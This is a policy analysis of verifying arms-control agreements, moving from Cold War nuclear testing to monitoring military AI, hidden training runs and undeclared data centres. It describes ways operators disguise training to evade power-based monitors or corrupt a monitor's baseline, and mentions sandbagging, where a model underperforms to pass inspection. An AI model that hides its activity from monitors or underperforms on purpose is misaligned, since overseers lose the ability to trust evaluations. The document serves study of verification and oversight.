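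A shared measurement can correct the systematic error that inflated the American estimates. Suppose both teams agree from measurements at the site that an explosion in Kazakhstan yielded 120 kilotons, and distant stations record it at magnitude 6.1. Without a correction, Evernden and Marsh's formula would give a yield of 473 kilotons. To get 120, analysts have to subtract a bias of about 0.48 from the magnitude, and they can then apply that correction to other explosions at the site. One test doesn't determine the correction exactly, because the rock varies and any single reading contains some random error, but it lets both sides use a figure they helped produce instead of arguing about geology.

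The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment with leading to the treaty's ratification in December 1990. Relations had improved greatly by then, so the experiment was probably not the only cause. It showed that each side would let the other's scientists take measurements at the site of a nuclear test, and a new verification protocol made such measurements part of the treaty. The practical benefit came late, since the Soviet Union had conducted its last nuclear test that October.

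In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) argue that the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification have been political rather than technical. The yield dispute fits this fairly well, because politics delayed the exchange of test data.

### Graduated responses and automatic penalties

In O'Neill's model, a government either makes an accusation or does nothing, and he acknowledges that this leaves out hedged accusations of different strengths. Real governments can match their response to the evidence by asking a question, requesting a visit, delaying a concession or suspending part of a treaty before they think of leaving it.

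The next table is based on an initial 2 per cent chance of cheating and the two-stage check described above, with independent errors. The last column uses the earlier decision rule to show how much harm a response could do to relations with a compliant state, compared with its benefit against a cheater, and still be worthwhile. The rule applies to any response, from a question to withdrawal from the treaty.

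| Evidence so far | Chance of cheating | Greatest acceptable harm, if the benefit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring result yet | 2% | 0.02 |
| Satellite alarm | 16% | 0.18 |
| Alarm, then a clean inspection | 1.8% | 0.02 |
| Alarm, then a confirming inspection | 89% | 8.3 |

An alarm alone easily justifies asking a state about it privately, since the question does almost no harm if the state is innocent, but an alarm alone would rarely justify suspending a treaty. After an inspection confirms the alarm, a response is worthwhile even if the harm it would do to relations with an innocent state is eight times the good it would do against a cheater.

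A government may never get past the early steps, however. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US arms control agency, made this argument in *After Detection, What?* (1961). He thought a state considering cheating worries less about detection than about what the other side will do afterwards. Democracies may find it hard to respond, because the evidence is often disputable and voters may not want to pay for new weapons. Iklé therefore wanted governments to plan how they would respond to a violation as carefully as they plan how to detect one.

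Automatic penalties would remove that hesitation, and with it the commitment problem that weakens deterrence. But they would also regularly punish parties that had complied. With 100 compliant sites and a false-accusation rate of 0.2 per cent at each, the chance of at least one false accusation is 18 per cent in each round. A treaty that automatically ended after a confirmed alarm would last five or six rounds on average, even if nobody cheated.

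The lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes opposed this kind of enforcement in *The New Sovereignty* (1995). They argued that states usually break treaties because the wording is vague, because they lack the means to comply, or because they need more time. Sanctions are costly and governments seldom use them, so the Chayeses preferred open information, practical help and settling disputes through discussion. The commission's record in the 1970s fits their description well. The dispute over the SS-19 was about a missing definition, and the 41 launchers were dismantled late.

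George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that most treaties show good compliance without penalties because they require little that states wouldn't have done anyway. An agreement that requires a real sacrifice creates more temptation to cheat, so it needs stronger enforcement. This makes it hard to generalize from the 1970s, when the two superpowers mostly agreed not to exceed arsenals that were already enormous.

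When a government receives an alarm, it doesn't know whether the other state is confused about its obligations, as the Chayeses describe, or determined to cheat, as Iklé describes. This uncertainty is a reason to make the early steps of a response automatic and leave the severe ones to judgement. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a similar approach for AI, in which anomalies in computing activity would trigger an inspection without any state having to make an accusation.

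### What if the cheater is playing for time?

Clarification takes time, and a cheater can use that time to finish the violation. In the earlier example of a state that secretly builds 20 extra missiles a year, its rival had 18 months to establish what was happening. The Standing Consultative Commission took about two years to settle the question of the Soviet silos, which would have been too long in that example. A cheater also loses nothing by agreeing to talk, so a state's willingness to talk is weak evidence of innocence.

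*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, NTI's history of the INF Treaty, records that the United States raised concerns about Russian violations from at least 2013 until it withdrew in 2019. Russia denied them and made countercharges. The two sides discussed the charges at length but had no agreed way to check them, because the treaty's inspections had stopped in 2001. By the end, American officials said that Russia had deployed several battalions of a banned cruise missile. The long argument over the Krasnoyarsk radar did less damage because the radar was still unfinished when Moscow gave it up.

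Deadlines help only if governments keep to them. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal allowed about five weeks to settle a dispute. A complaint to the UN Security Council could then restore sanctions after another 30 days. Britain, France and Germany started the dispute process in January 2020 and then extended it. UN sanctions did not return until September 2025, by which time Iran had enriched uranium close to weapons grade.

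Another remedy is to stop the suspect activity while the talks continue. When the Soviet Union fell behind in dismantling its old launchers in 1976, the United States asked it not to begin sea trials of any more submarines carrying the replacements until the work was complete, and Moscow agreed. The Soviet Union therefore gained nothing from the delay, and the Americans did not have to prove bad faith. Such a pause does little harm to a compliant state if the project can wait, but it has no effect on work at a site that nobody has found.

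## What would monitors of military AI observe, and where would they err?

On 19 November 2026 President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen. The next day the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two had agreed on a rule for military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI.) He also gave a narrower version of the rule, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

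This wording is Bessent's, and his two versions would ban different things. A drone that picks its own target would break the first, but it would break the second only if the strike counts as "major". The Reuters report refers to "other safeguards" without naming any, and it mentions no verification. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Trump and Xi also signed a declaration with President Putin that day, but it announced no arms-control commitments, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026).

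CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes an earlier step, from September 2026. Each side might use such a channel to ask about a system that worries it, as the Americans and Soviets did through their commission in the 1970s, but the channel would not let either side check the answer.

Governments could make at least two other kinds of rule for military AI, and monitors would have to look for different things under each.

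| Kind of rule | Example | What a rival could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over weapons or nuclear decisions | No nuclear launch without a human decision | Procedures, exercises, control rooms and, if the other side shares them, decision logs |
| Limits on what deployed systems may do | Drones may not select human targets | Weapons tests, wreckage and behaviour in combat |
| Limits or declarations on large training runs | States must declare every run above a set size | Chips, buildings, electricity use and network traffic |

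Vaynman and Volpe, who compared missile silos with biotechnology, use two variables to explain why some technologies are harder to control than others. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian use. If the two look alike, inspectors need closer access to detect a violation. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the civilian economy. Deeper integration means that inspectors with close access would see more unrelated secrets, which worsens the trade-off between transparency and security. Agreements are hardest to reach when a technology is both hard to distinguish and widely integrated.

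AI does badly on both variables. The same chips can train a translation service or a system that finds targets, and the same data centre can serve banks and an army. A rule about nuclear launch decisions has less to do with the civilian economy, but verifying it would require inspectors to enter some of a state's most secret sites.

### Did a human decide?

Inspectors could visit a command post, read its procedures and watch a drill. They would see whether an officer approves the computer's targets before a weapon fires, but not how carefully the officer reviews them. Suppose software proposes 300 targets an hour and one officer approves them all. The officer has 12 seconds for each target, too little time to check the evidence. The inspectors find an officer and a complete log of approvals, so their government accepts the state as compliant. This is a missed violation if the rule requires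 a human to decide, but the state may have complied if the rule only requires a human to be "involved", as in Bessent's wording.

A better test would be to plant some obviously bad targets. Suppose an officer who checks each target rejects 90 per cent of the bad ones, while one who approves out of habit rejects 10 per cent. If inspectors mix in ten such targets and require at least five rejections, they will almost never confuse the two officers. But an officer who knows inspectors are watching may check more carefully than he would in a war.

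A false accusation could begin with an exercise. Suppose a state tests its communications by having a computer send practice launch orders without a human operator. A rival intercepts the orders, concludes that software can launch the state's missiles, and says so publicly.

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could pass launch orders to surviving missiles if a nuclear attack destroyed the leadership. Western writers have often described it as fully automatic, but people who worked on it later said that officers in a bunker would still have made the decision to launch. A satellite can't show whether a person or a machine would make that decision.

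No method of checking human control appears to have a measured error rate. Researchers would first have to agree on what counts as a human decision, and the two governments have not published a definition.

### The same drone with different software

A ban on drones that select human targets restricts software, so a legal drone and an illegal one can look identical. Suppose inspectors test a drone that asks its operator to confirm every target. After they leave, the army installs an update that removes the request. The inspectors' government misses the violation because it still relies on the report from before the update.

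Suppose an operator selects a tank, the enemy then jams the drone's radio link, and the drone continues to the tank by itself. Observers who recorded the strike know only that the drone had no contact with its operator when it hit, and their government falsely accuses the state that launched the drone of letting it choose its own target. The accused state's logs would clear it, but it may not want to share them and could have forged them.

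Frequent software updates quickly make any inspection out of date. If an army has 10,000 drones and updates them monthly, it installs new software 120,000 times a year. The INF Treaty, which covered missiles that changed slowly, began by allowing each side 20 short-notice inspections a year.

Inspectors could record a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A later check would reveal any update but not whether it mattered, because a new map changes the fingerprint just as a new rule for choosing targets does. Inspectors also need to know that the drone is running the file they checked, not just storing it.

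A state that deletes a model in front of inspectors may have kept a copy, whereas one that destroys a missile has one missile fewer. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, takes up about one terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte. That fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a connection of 10 gigabits a second could transfer it in under 14 minutes.

Even inspectors who test the right software may be misled, because a system can behave differently during a test. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognized an emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during the test. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads, and the equivalent for a weapon would be to measure its behavior in combat.

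The difference can be unintentional. A machine-learning system that performs well on a clear test range may misidentify people in smoke or rubble. Developers may also make a model underperform on purpose to pass an inspection, which researchers call sandbagging. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, lists sandbagging among the open-ended challenges of evaluating models. As with human control, nobody seems to have measured how often inspectors would miss a forbidden capability in a deployed weapon, or report one that wasn't there.

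### Can a meter recognize training?

Monitors have better evidence about large training runs, because training requires many specialized chips and a lot of electricity. Training adjusts a model's parameters, while inference runs the finished model without changing them. Some proposed agreements would restrict training above a set size but allow inference, so inspectors would need to tell the two apart. In 2026 researchers began to measure how well this can be done.

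In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that AI chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use, to detect AI training. They collected readings from 1,404 runs on nine types of graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that does most AI computing. A classifier labelled short stretches of each run, usually 30 seconds long, as training or other work. It correctly labelled 98.9 per cent of the training and mislabelled 3.1 per cent of the other work as training.

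These readings pass through software that the operator controls, so a cheater could forge them unless the chips had special protection. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the cables that power a GPU. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work and distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy.

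Both methods learn from examples of training. The monitor in Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) instead used recordings of only the work an operator had declared, and treated anything that looked different as suspicious. It caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson inserted into declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

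For whole data centres, researchers have had to rely on simulation. In large training runs, chips compute at high power and then exchange results at lower power, repeating this cycle about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on the building's power supply and searched its readings for this cycle, whose timing drifts as chips slow down or overheat. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for each five-minute window, they detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

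| Study | Material | Detection probability | False alarms | Attempt to deceive the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine GPU types | 98.9% overall; 43–87% for the hardest unfamiliar disguises | 3.1% | Yes, over five rounds |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1,610 recordings of one GPU, 680 of them disguised | At least 99% for three unfamiliar disguises; 48–88% for a fourth | 97% overall accuracy on undisguised work | Yes, with four disguises |
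| Kimpson | 23.4 hours on one GPU | All 188 hidden episodes | One in 8.8 hours | Yes, but not adapted to the monitor |
| Kimpson, Baker and Graham | Simulated data centres | At least 96% undisguised; 87% over a day against the best disguise | 1% per five minutes; about 0.1% over a day | Yes, with eight strategies |

The four studies test whether undeclared training looks different from permitted work. None tests the broader question of whether auditors could catch a false statement about the size or content of a declared training run.

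### When the operator is trying to hide

Detection rates fall most when the operator knows how the monitor works. Rahman and Tajdari took turns improving the classifier and inventing ways around it. In the last round, the evader could examine the classifier's internals, and some new disguises evaded it up to 94 per cent of the time. After retraining on those disguises, the classifier caught all of them, but its detection rate for related disguises it had not seen was between 43 and 87 per cent.

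A regulator won't have examples of every trick in advance, so the results for unfamiliar disguises are the more realistic guide.

Training was hardest for both classifiers to detect when the operator mixed a little of it with a lot of inference. In this disguise, the operator adjusts only a small set of added parameters, a technique called low-rank adaptation, and runs ordinary inference between stretches of training. In Gargiulo and Kulp's test, the classifier caught this between 48 and 88 per cent of the time. They raised detection to at least 98 per cent by adding a rule that checks for the brief dip in power when the chip updates the parameters.

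Suppose a state has declared that a data centre only runs existing models, but at night its engineers use low-rank adaptation to train one of them to find targets in drone video. The monitor has no rule for the dip and the recordings look like inference, so the verifying government misses the violation and reports that the site is complying.

Hiding a training run takes extra computing power. Gargiulo and Kulp's four disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. In the data-centre simulation, the best disguise varied the amount of work in each step, which made the rhythm of training less regular. It hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute windows, but in a small real training run it took 93 per cent more computing to reach the same result. When Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence from a whole day, they caught 87 per cent of these simulated runs. Watching longer would not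 necessarily catch the rest, because in 25 of the 200 simulated runs the evidence did not build up over time.

Kimpson's single-chip monitor has a different weakness, because it depends on an honest recording of permitted work. In one test he added 18 five-second windows of training, a minute and a half in all, to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed every window of the best-disguised training, in which training and inference shared the chip. It still raised no alarm on permitted work, so the verifier would have seen nothing wrong. Inspectors could check the monitor by running some known training, but undisguised training still set it off, so a compromised monitor would pass that test. To expose the problem, they would need to run training about as hard to detect as the cheating they feared.

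### What sets off a false alarm

The simulated data-centre monitor detects training by its regular rhythm, but some permitted work has a similar rhythm. Large AI services sometimes dedicate a group of servers to processing users' prompts, and under steady demand these servers may repeat the same operations at regular intervals. A government that treated the resulting alarm as proof of secret training would make a false accusation. Kimpson and colleagues also found a regular pulse in a real GPU that came from its power management, not from the program it was running.

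An alarm from Kimpson's single-chip monitor means only that the chip is doing something the operator didn't declare. When he ran undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time. If operators had to declare all their work, the alarm would be correct, but it would not show that anyone was training a model, since an engineer might have forgotten to list some other job.

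The rarer secret training is, the larger the share of alarms that are false. Suppose that 1 per cent of monitored chips are secretly training at any moment. With Rahman and Tajdari's overall error rates, only about a quarter of the alarms would be correct. If the training is disguised in a way that the classifier catches 43 per cent of the time, that falls to about one in eight.

False alarms also increase with the number of chips. One false alarm in 8.8 hours is easy to investigate, but if 10,000 chips each raised false alarms at that rate, inspectors would get about 1,100 an hour. The true rate could be lower or higher, since almost all of those 8.8 hours were idle time. Kimpson's test included only 28 minutes of declared inference. There were no alarms in that time, but so short a test is still compatible with a rate as high as about six false alarms an hour.

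Monitoring a whole building reduces the number of alarms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts (MW). If monitors ran a new day-long test at each of them every day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per test, they would get one false alarm every two days on average. One continuous test at each site would do better, because it is designed to keep the total chance of a false alarm there below 0.1 per cent however long it runs. That guarantee holds only if permitted work in a real building resembles the simulated work used to set the threshold.

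### How much computing electricity can account for

A treaty might limit the total amount of computing rather than ban undeclared training. Electricity use is a poor measure of computing, because the energy needed for each calculation depends on the numbers involved, their format and the speed of the chip. An operator could declare energy-intensive calculations, perform ones that need less energy, and use the remaining electricity for secret work.

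Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, demonstrated this on a real GPU. They hid work equal to 41 per cent of the chip's capacity while its total energy use remained consistent with the declaration. In the worst case they could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of capacity. (The figure can exceed 100 per cent because secret work may use a simpler number format that the chip processes faster.)

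Further checks could reduce the worst case to about 6 per cent. For these, the verifier would have to repeat the declared work on its own hardware and know the speed of the monitored chip, which no deployable method yet measures reliably. The figure also assumes that the secret work resembles two types the researchers measured. These percentages are limits on what could be hidden and do not measure how often a monitor would miss a cheater or accuse an honest operator.

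### Looking for data centres nobody declared

All of these meters require inspectors to know where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 MW, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Satellites may miss smaller data centres, which look much like other buildings. Nobody appears to have measured the detection probability by hiding real sites and asking analysts to find them.

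The research group Epoch AI has located sites that hold 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The group looked only for large sites and used public information, so this figure isn't a detection rate. An intelligence agency would find more sites, but not all of them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect data centres that are under water or otherwise well hidden to be hard to detect through inspections and similar methods.

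Monitors could also make false accusations. Scher and Thiergart warn that some detection methods may not distinguish data centres from other underground construction. A state that digs a bunker could be accused of hiding chips, much as North Korea was suspected of building a reactor in tunnels at Kumchang-ri that turned out to be empty.

Electricity records could help monitors detect smaller sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) considers a secret training run spread over many small groups of chips in the United States. Even 16 H100s with their cooling would use about 26 kilowatts (kW) day and night, as much as 20 households, while most businesses use much less power when they close.

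To estimate false alarms, Parshall counted the ordinary buildings with a similarly constant load. There were 6 among 796 measured buildings that average more than 50 kW, and about 7 or 8 among 492,000 in a computer model that represents the whole country. If the measured rate applied to all 492,000, inspectors would have about 3,700 innocent buildings to visit, several hundred times as many as in the model. The measured buildings are a convenience sample, and the model may leave out unusual businesses, so the true figure could be far from both estimates.

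Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. At the peak, about 4,000 secret cannabis farms in British Columbia were stealing electricity, each using 20 to 40 kW by Parshall's estimate. The power company compared the electricity entering each part of its network with what its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the annual theft by more than 80 per cent. This shows that the method can find stolen electricity, but it might miss a government's secret data centre that paid for its power.

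A careful cheater would put its chips inside a factory that already uses far more electricity than the chips do. Parshall concludes that grid data can't reveal these sites directly, so inspectors would have to visit possible hosts. They could calculate the number of visits with the formula that nuclear inspectors use to choose containers. For example, there might be 100,000 possible hosts, and inspectors might want a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one secret site.

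| Secret sites among 100,000 hosts | Visits needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | About 25,900 |
| 100 | About 2,950 |
| 1,000 | About 300 |

Spreading a training run over more sites therefore makes it easier to discover, as long as inspectors can recognize the chips. Parshall finds that many scenarios would require roughly 30,000 visits a year, about as many as American workplace-safety inspectors already make. A democracy might manage that at home, but letting a rival's inspectors into 30,000 factories a year would be harder to accept. The INF Treaty's inspection quotas were tiny by comparison.

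### What could inspectors verify in five years?

Harack and colleagues rated the prospects for verifying several kinds of agreement immediately and after five years of serious effort. Three of their ratings bear on military AI.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
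| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

These judgements rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Developers could train large models across many small data centres, better methods would quickly reduce the computing needed, and armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for work they wanted to keep secret. Agreements might have to cover even those uses.

Verifying how states use their data centres would depend on equipment that does not exist at scale. In one proposed scheme, states would install verification hardware in their data centres and build a shared data centre that both sides had checked. The shared centre would examine evidence about each side's computing and report whether the rules had been followed, without revealing anything else. Weapons are harder to verify because they move around, and because a state is unlikely to let a rival study the software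 that guides them in battle.

These ratings are expert opinions about what is possible, and they don't include error rates. The experiments of 2026 partly support the optimism about data centres, because training is easier to recognize from outside than an operator might hope. But the real measurements covered at most eight chips working together, and the data-centre result came from a simulation, so the rating of "no" for current verification still seems about right. No comparable evidence has appeared for weapons. The Trump–Xi understanding therefore concerns the kind of military AI rule that is hardest to check.

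### If a fifth of the chips are out of sight

The Oxford report also raises the question of how certain a verifying state must be that the other side is complying. If inspectors can monitor 80 per cent of a rival's chips and find no violations, for example, their government must still decide what to conclude about the other 20 per cent.

When inspectors cannot see every chip, the value of a clean result depends on whether a cheater would choose where to cheat. In the earlier example, the monitor covered everything, and a clean result lowered the chance of cheating from 20 per cent to just under 3 per cent. If a fifth of the chips are out of sight and a cheater would use chips at random, the chance falls only to about 7 per cent. But a cheater who knows which chips the inspectors can see would use the others, so the chance stays at 20 per cent because a clean result is equally likely from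 a cheater and a compliant state.

Untraced chips aren't evidence of a violation. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced chips to a particular company, which leaves 22 per cent untraced. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute about a quarter of those to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Some chips may be untraced because someone resold them or put them in storage. A government that assumed every untraced chip was being hidden would make many false accusations.

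If inspectors counted the most advanced chips as they left the factory, they would know how many new ones were unaccounted for, even if they couldn't find them. Counting would be easier because one company, TSMC, makes almost all of these chips, and only three companies make the special memory they need. The count would not include chips made before it began.

The number of chips out of sight matters more than the percentage of chips out of sight. Parshall estimates that about 20,000 H100s, running constantly, could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in two years. A hidden fifth of a rival's chips would need four years for the same run if the rival had 50,000 H100s, but only about ten weeks if it had a million.

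## Which error should a military AI agreement tolerate less?

A government that has found nothing wrong at the data centres it can see must still decide how strong its suspicion about the rest has to be before it acts. By the decision rule from the seismic example, that depends on how likely cheating is and on how the harm of a false accusation compares with the harm of a missed violation. Nobody has measured how the two harms compare for military AI. Writers disagree about it mainly because they disagree about how much a lead in AI is worth and whether a rival could regain it.

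### The case for fearing missed violations

A missed violation would do the most harm if it gave the cheater a lead that its rivals could never close. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, a position that lets a state get its way indefinitely by every means of power.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) describe in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* how a small lead could become decisive. In what they call an "intelligence recursion", AI systems do all the research that produces the next AI systems, without human involvement. A state that reached this point a few months before its rival might pull far ahead. They are answering two critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who had pointed out that the United States and China are probably only months apart.

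Much of Hendrycks and Khoja's evidence consists of predictions by the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written that a temporary lead could become a durable one, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has discussed fitting a decade of research into a year. Company heads have a reason to talk up the technology, since doing so attracts investment. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a government can't base its security on the hope that these predictions are wrong.

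Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that any lead would be decisive. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not let one nuclear power safely disarm another. The attacker would have to destroy the other side's weapons before launch or stop them in flight, and it could never test either plan under real conditions. The defender could add decoys, move its forces at random, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver the weapons.

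Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that AI will probably advance in many small steps and faster in some fields than in others. New discoveries also take time to test and manufacture, so neither side would gain complete control in a single moment.

A lead can still matter a great deal without being decisive. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, take this to mean that a single company can now produce offensive cyber weapons on an industrial scale. The disclosure is good evidence that a lead can bring a serious military capability, but not that this capability could disarm a nuclear power. Fearon also expects a leap in attack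 to bring a leap in defence if both sides have the technology.

A trained model is easy to copy, which makes a missed violation hard to reverse. It also makes the resulting lead harder to keep, because a rival that can steal the model can copy it too. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state steals the weights of an American model (the numbers that make up the trained system). Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might be content to let the Americans get there first and then obtain the results by espionage.

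Detection may also come too late to be useful. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) considers a "fast takeoff" that takes minutes, hours or days, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence. A monitor that checks chips and buildings can miss progress from better methods. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors, partly because of better algorithms. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* doubts the common assumption that great powers would recognize a rival's critical threshold in time.

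A state may not even need to break a rule on training to give a model new abilities. Daley points out that an operator can do so by giving the model more computing power to reason with, which requires no new training run.

### The case for fearing false accusations

A compliant state can hardly prove that it has no hidden project. In an example from AI Frontiers, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, and the United States concludes that it is surging ahead in AI. Chinese officials could show inspectors the cloud service, but they couldn't prove that the chips would never be used for anything else. Dodge and Hochberg observe that one model can write a legal brief in the morning, draft a fraudulent email at noon and help design proteins in the evening, and that an inspector would have nothing to count. They use this to argue against arms control, but it also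 means that an innocent state has no physical evidence to clear itself with.

*The Manhattan Trap* replies that a project to build superintelligence would be easier to recognize than military AI in general. It would need the largest data centres, and the economy would not yet depend on it. These are Vaynman and Volpe's two variables, but their own essay for Kreps and colleagues is more pessimistic and places AI in a "dead zone" for arms control.

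The gloomier view fits present conditions better. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that several American developers openly aim to build AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks. Those companies also sell their models to the public, so one large training run can both produce a commercial product and be a step towards superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* concedes that its case would weaken further if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power.

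An accusation would also come when the United States and China are already competing over AI. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" and a Chinese five-year plan that calls for seizing the "commanding heights" of science and technology. Both countries already have the companies, chips and data centres to speed up AI development as soon as an agreement fails.

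On the other hand, if they are racing anyway, there is less restraint for a false accusation to destroy. How much less depends on the agreement. If it only required each side to declare its large training runs, they would lose some warning if it collapsed. If it stopped such runs, its collapse would free both sides to resume them at once. An article in Lawfare argues that competition in AI is not a race because it has no finish line. If that is right, neither a missed violation nor a delay caused by a false accusation settles who wins.

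The worst result of a false accusation would be an attack on a state that had complied with the agreement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, but it gives several reasons to doubt they would do so over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, strikes might not eliminate the rival's programme, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons.

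Recent experience with Iran supports the doubt about strikes. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and make it negotiate away its programme have not succeeded so far. Unlike Iran, China could also retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Sabotage is a more likely response than open war. Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about a rival's progress matter more than the progress itself. He also argues that cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations are harder to deter than air raids because the attacker may hope to stay hidden. A false accusation made only in secret could therefore do serious damage, and the accused state would have no chance to rebut it.

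### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed making sabotage the normal way to enforce restraint, in a system they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If a state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would disable the project, at first by cyberattack and perhaps eventually by striking its data centres. A state that expected this response would not try.

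MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power retaliates once it knows an attack has happened. Under MAIM, a state instead acts beforehand, on its own judgement of what a rival's project is and how far it has got, so the strategy depends on correct signals. AI Frontiers points out that a false signal could lead a state to sabotage a harmless project and set off retaliation, while a missed one could let a rival reach superintelligence unopposed.

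MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that states could not clearly define or monitor the red lines, and doubts that sabotage could stop a rival's progress. Mazarr thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also quotes an earlier essay he wrote with two colleagues, which warned that each side would watch the other so anxiously that the result "could be a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

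Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They recommend an agreed ladder of escalation, talks about red lines, and verification, so that a state would begin with small interventions that show its growing concern. They also consider frontier projects easy to disrupt, because data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground and the chip supply is fragile.

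They are right that fear of a rival's AI could lead to sabotage whether or not anyone adopts the doctrine. But their clearest red line, fully autonomous AI research, is hard to see from outside. A data centre where thousands of AI agents do research may look much like one where the agents serve paying customers. Meters can often be used to distinguish training from inference, but autonomous research would involve both.

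They also say that MAIM works even if the victim can't tell who sabotaged it. Anonymity may help with deterrence, but it makes errors harder to correct. A compliant state whose training runs keep failing may not know which rival is responsible or what that rival suspected.

### How good would verification have to be?

We can use an example from *The Manhattan Trap* to work out how imperfect verification could be and still prevent a race.

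Suppose the United States puts the chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds at 10 per cent. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, and it considers that outcome just as disastrous. It therefore builds. But if monitors with at least a 56 per cent chance of finding a Chinese project had found nothing, the chance of a hidden project would be below 10 per cent, and the United States would be safer holding back. (This ignores false alarms, which would raise the figure slightly.)

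A government more confident of keeping control of its AI would need much better monitors. If American leaders put the chance of losing control at 2 per cent, monitors would need about a 92 per cent chance of detecting a violation. So modest verification may be enough for leaders who fear their own technology, but not for those who mainly fear China's.

Dodge and Hochberg, who write for the National Institute for Public Policy, think that verification could not work at all. They argue that arms control depends on counting weapons and capping them, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability that depends on chips, factories, talent and electricity. They expect China to sign an agreement and cheat while American law held American companies to it. They would rather keep advanced chips and the tools for making them out of China's hands. (Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the section that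 contains the argument about counting and capping, according to a note at the end of the article.)

They are right that an agreement can't count a model's uses the way it counts missiles. They also say that nobody can inspect or limit computing time, but experiments in 2026 have begun to show that meters can reveal a good deal about what chips are doing. Their own policy would require similar knowledge, because a government can't keep chips from China, including chips already sold, without finding out where they go. They cite a Singapore case in which prosecutors charged three men with lying about the destination of AI servers, so export controls miss violations too.

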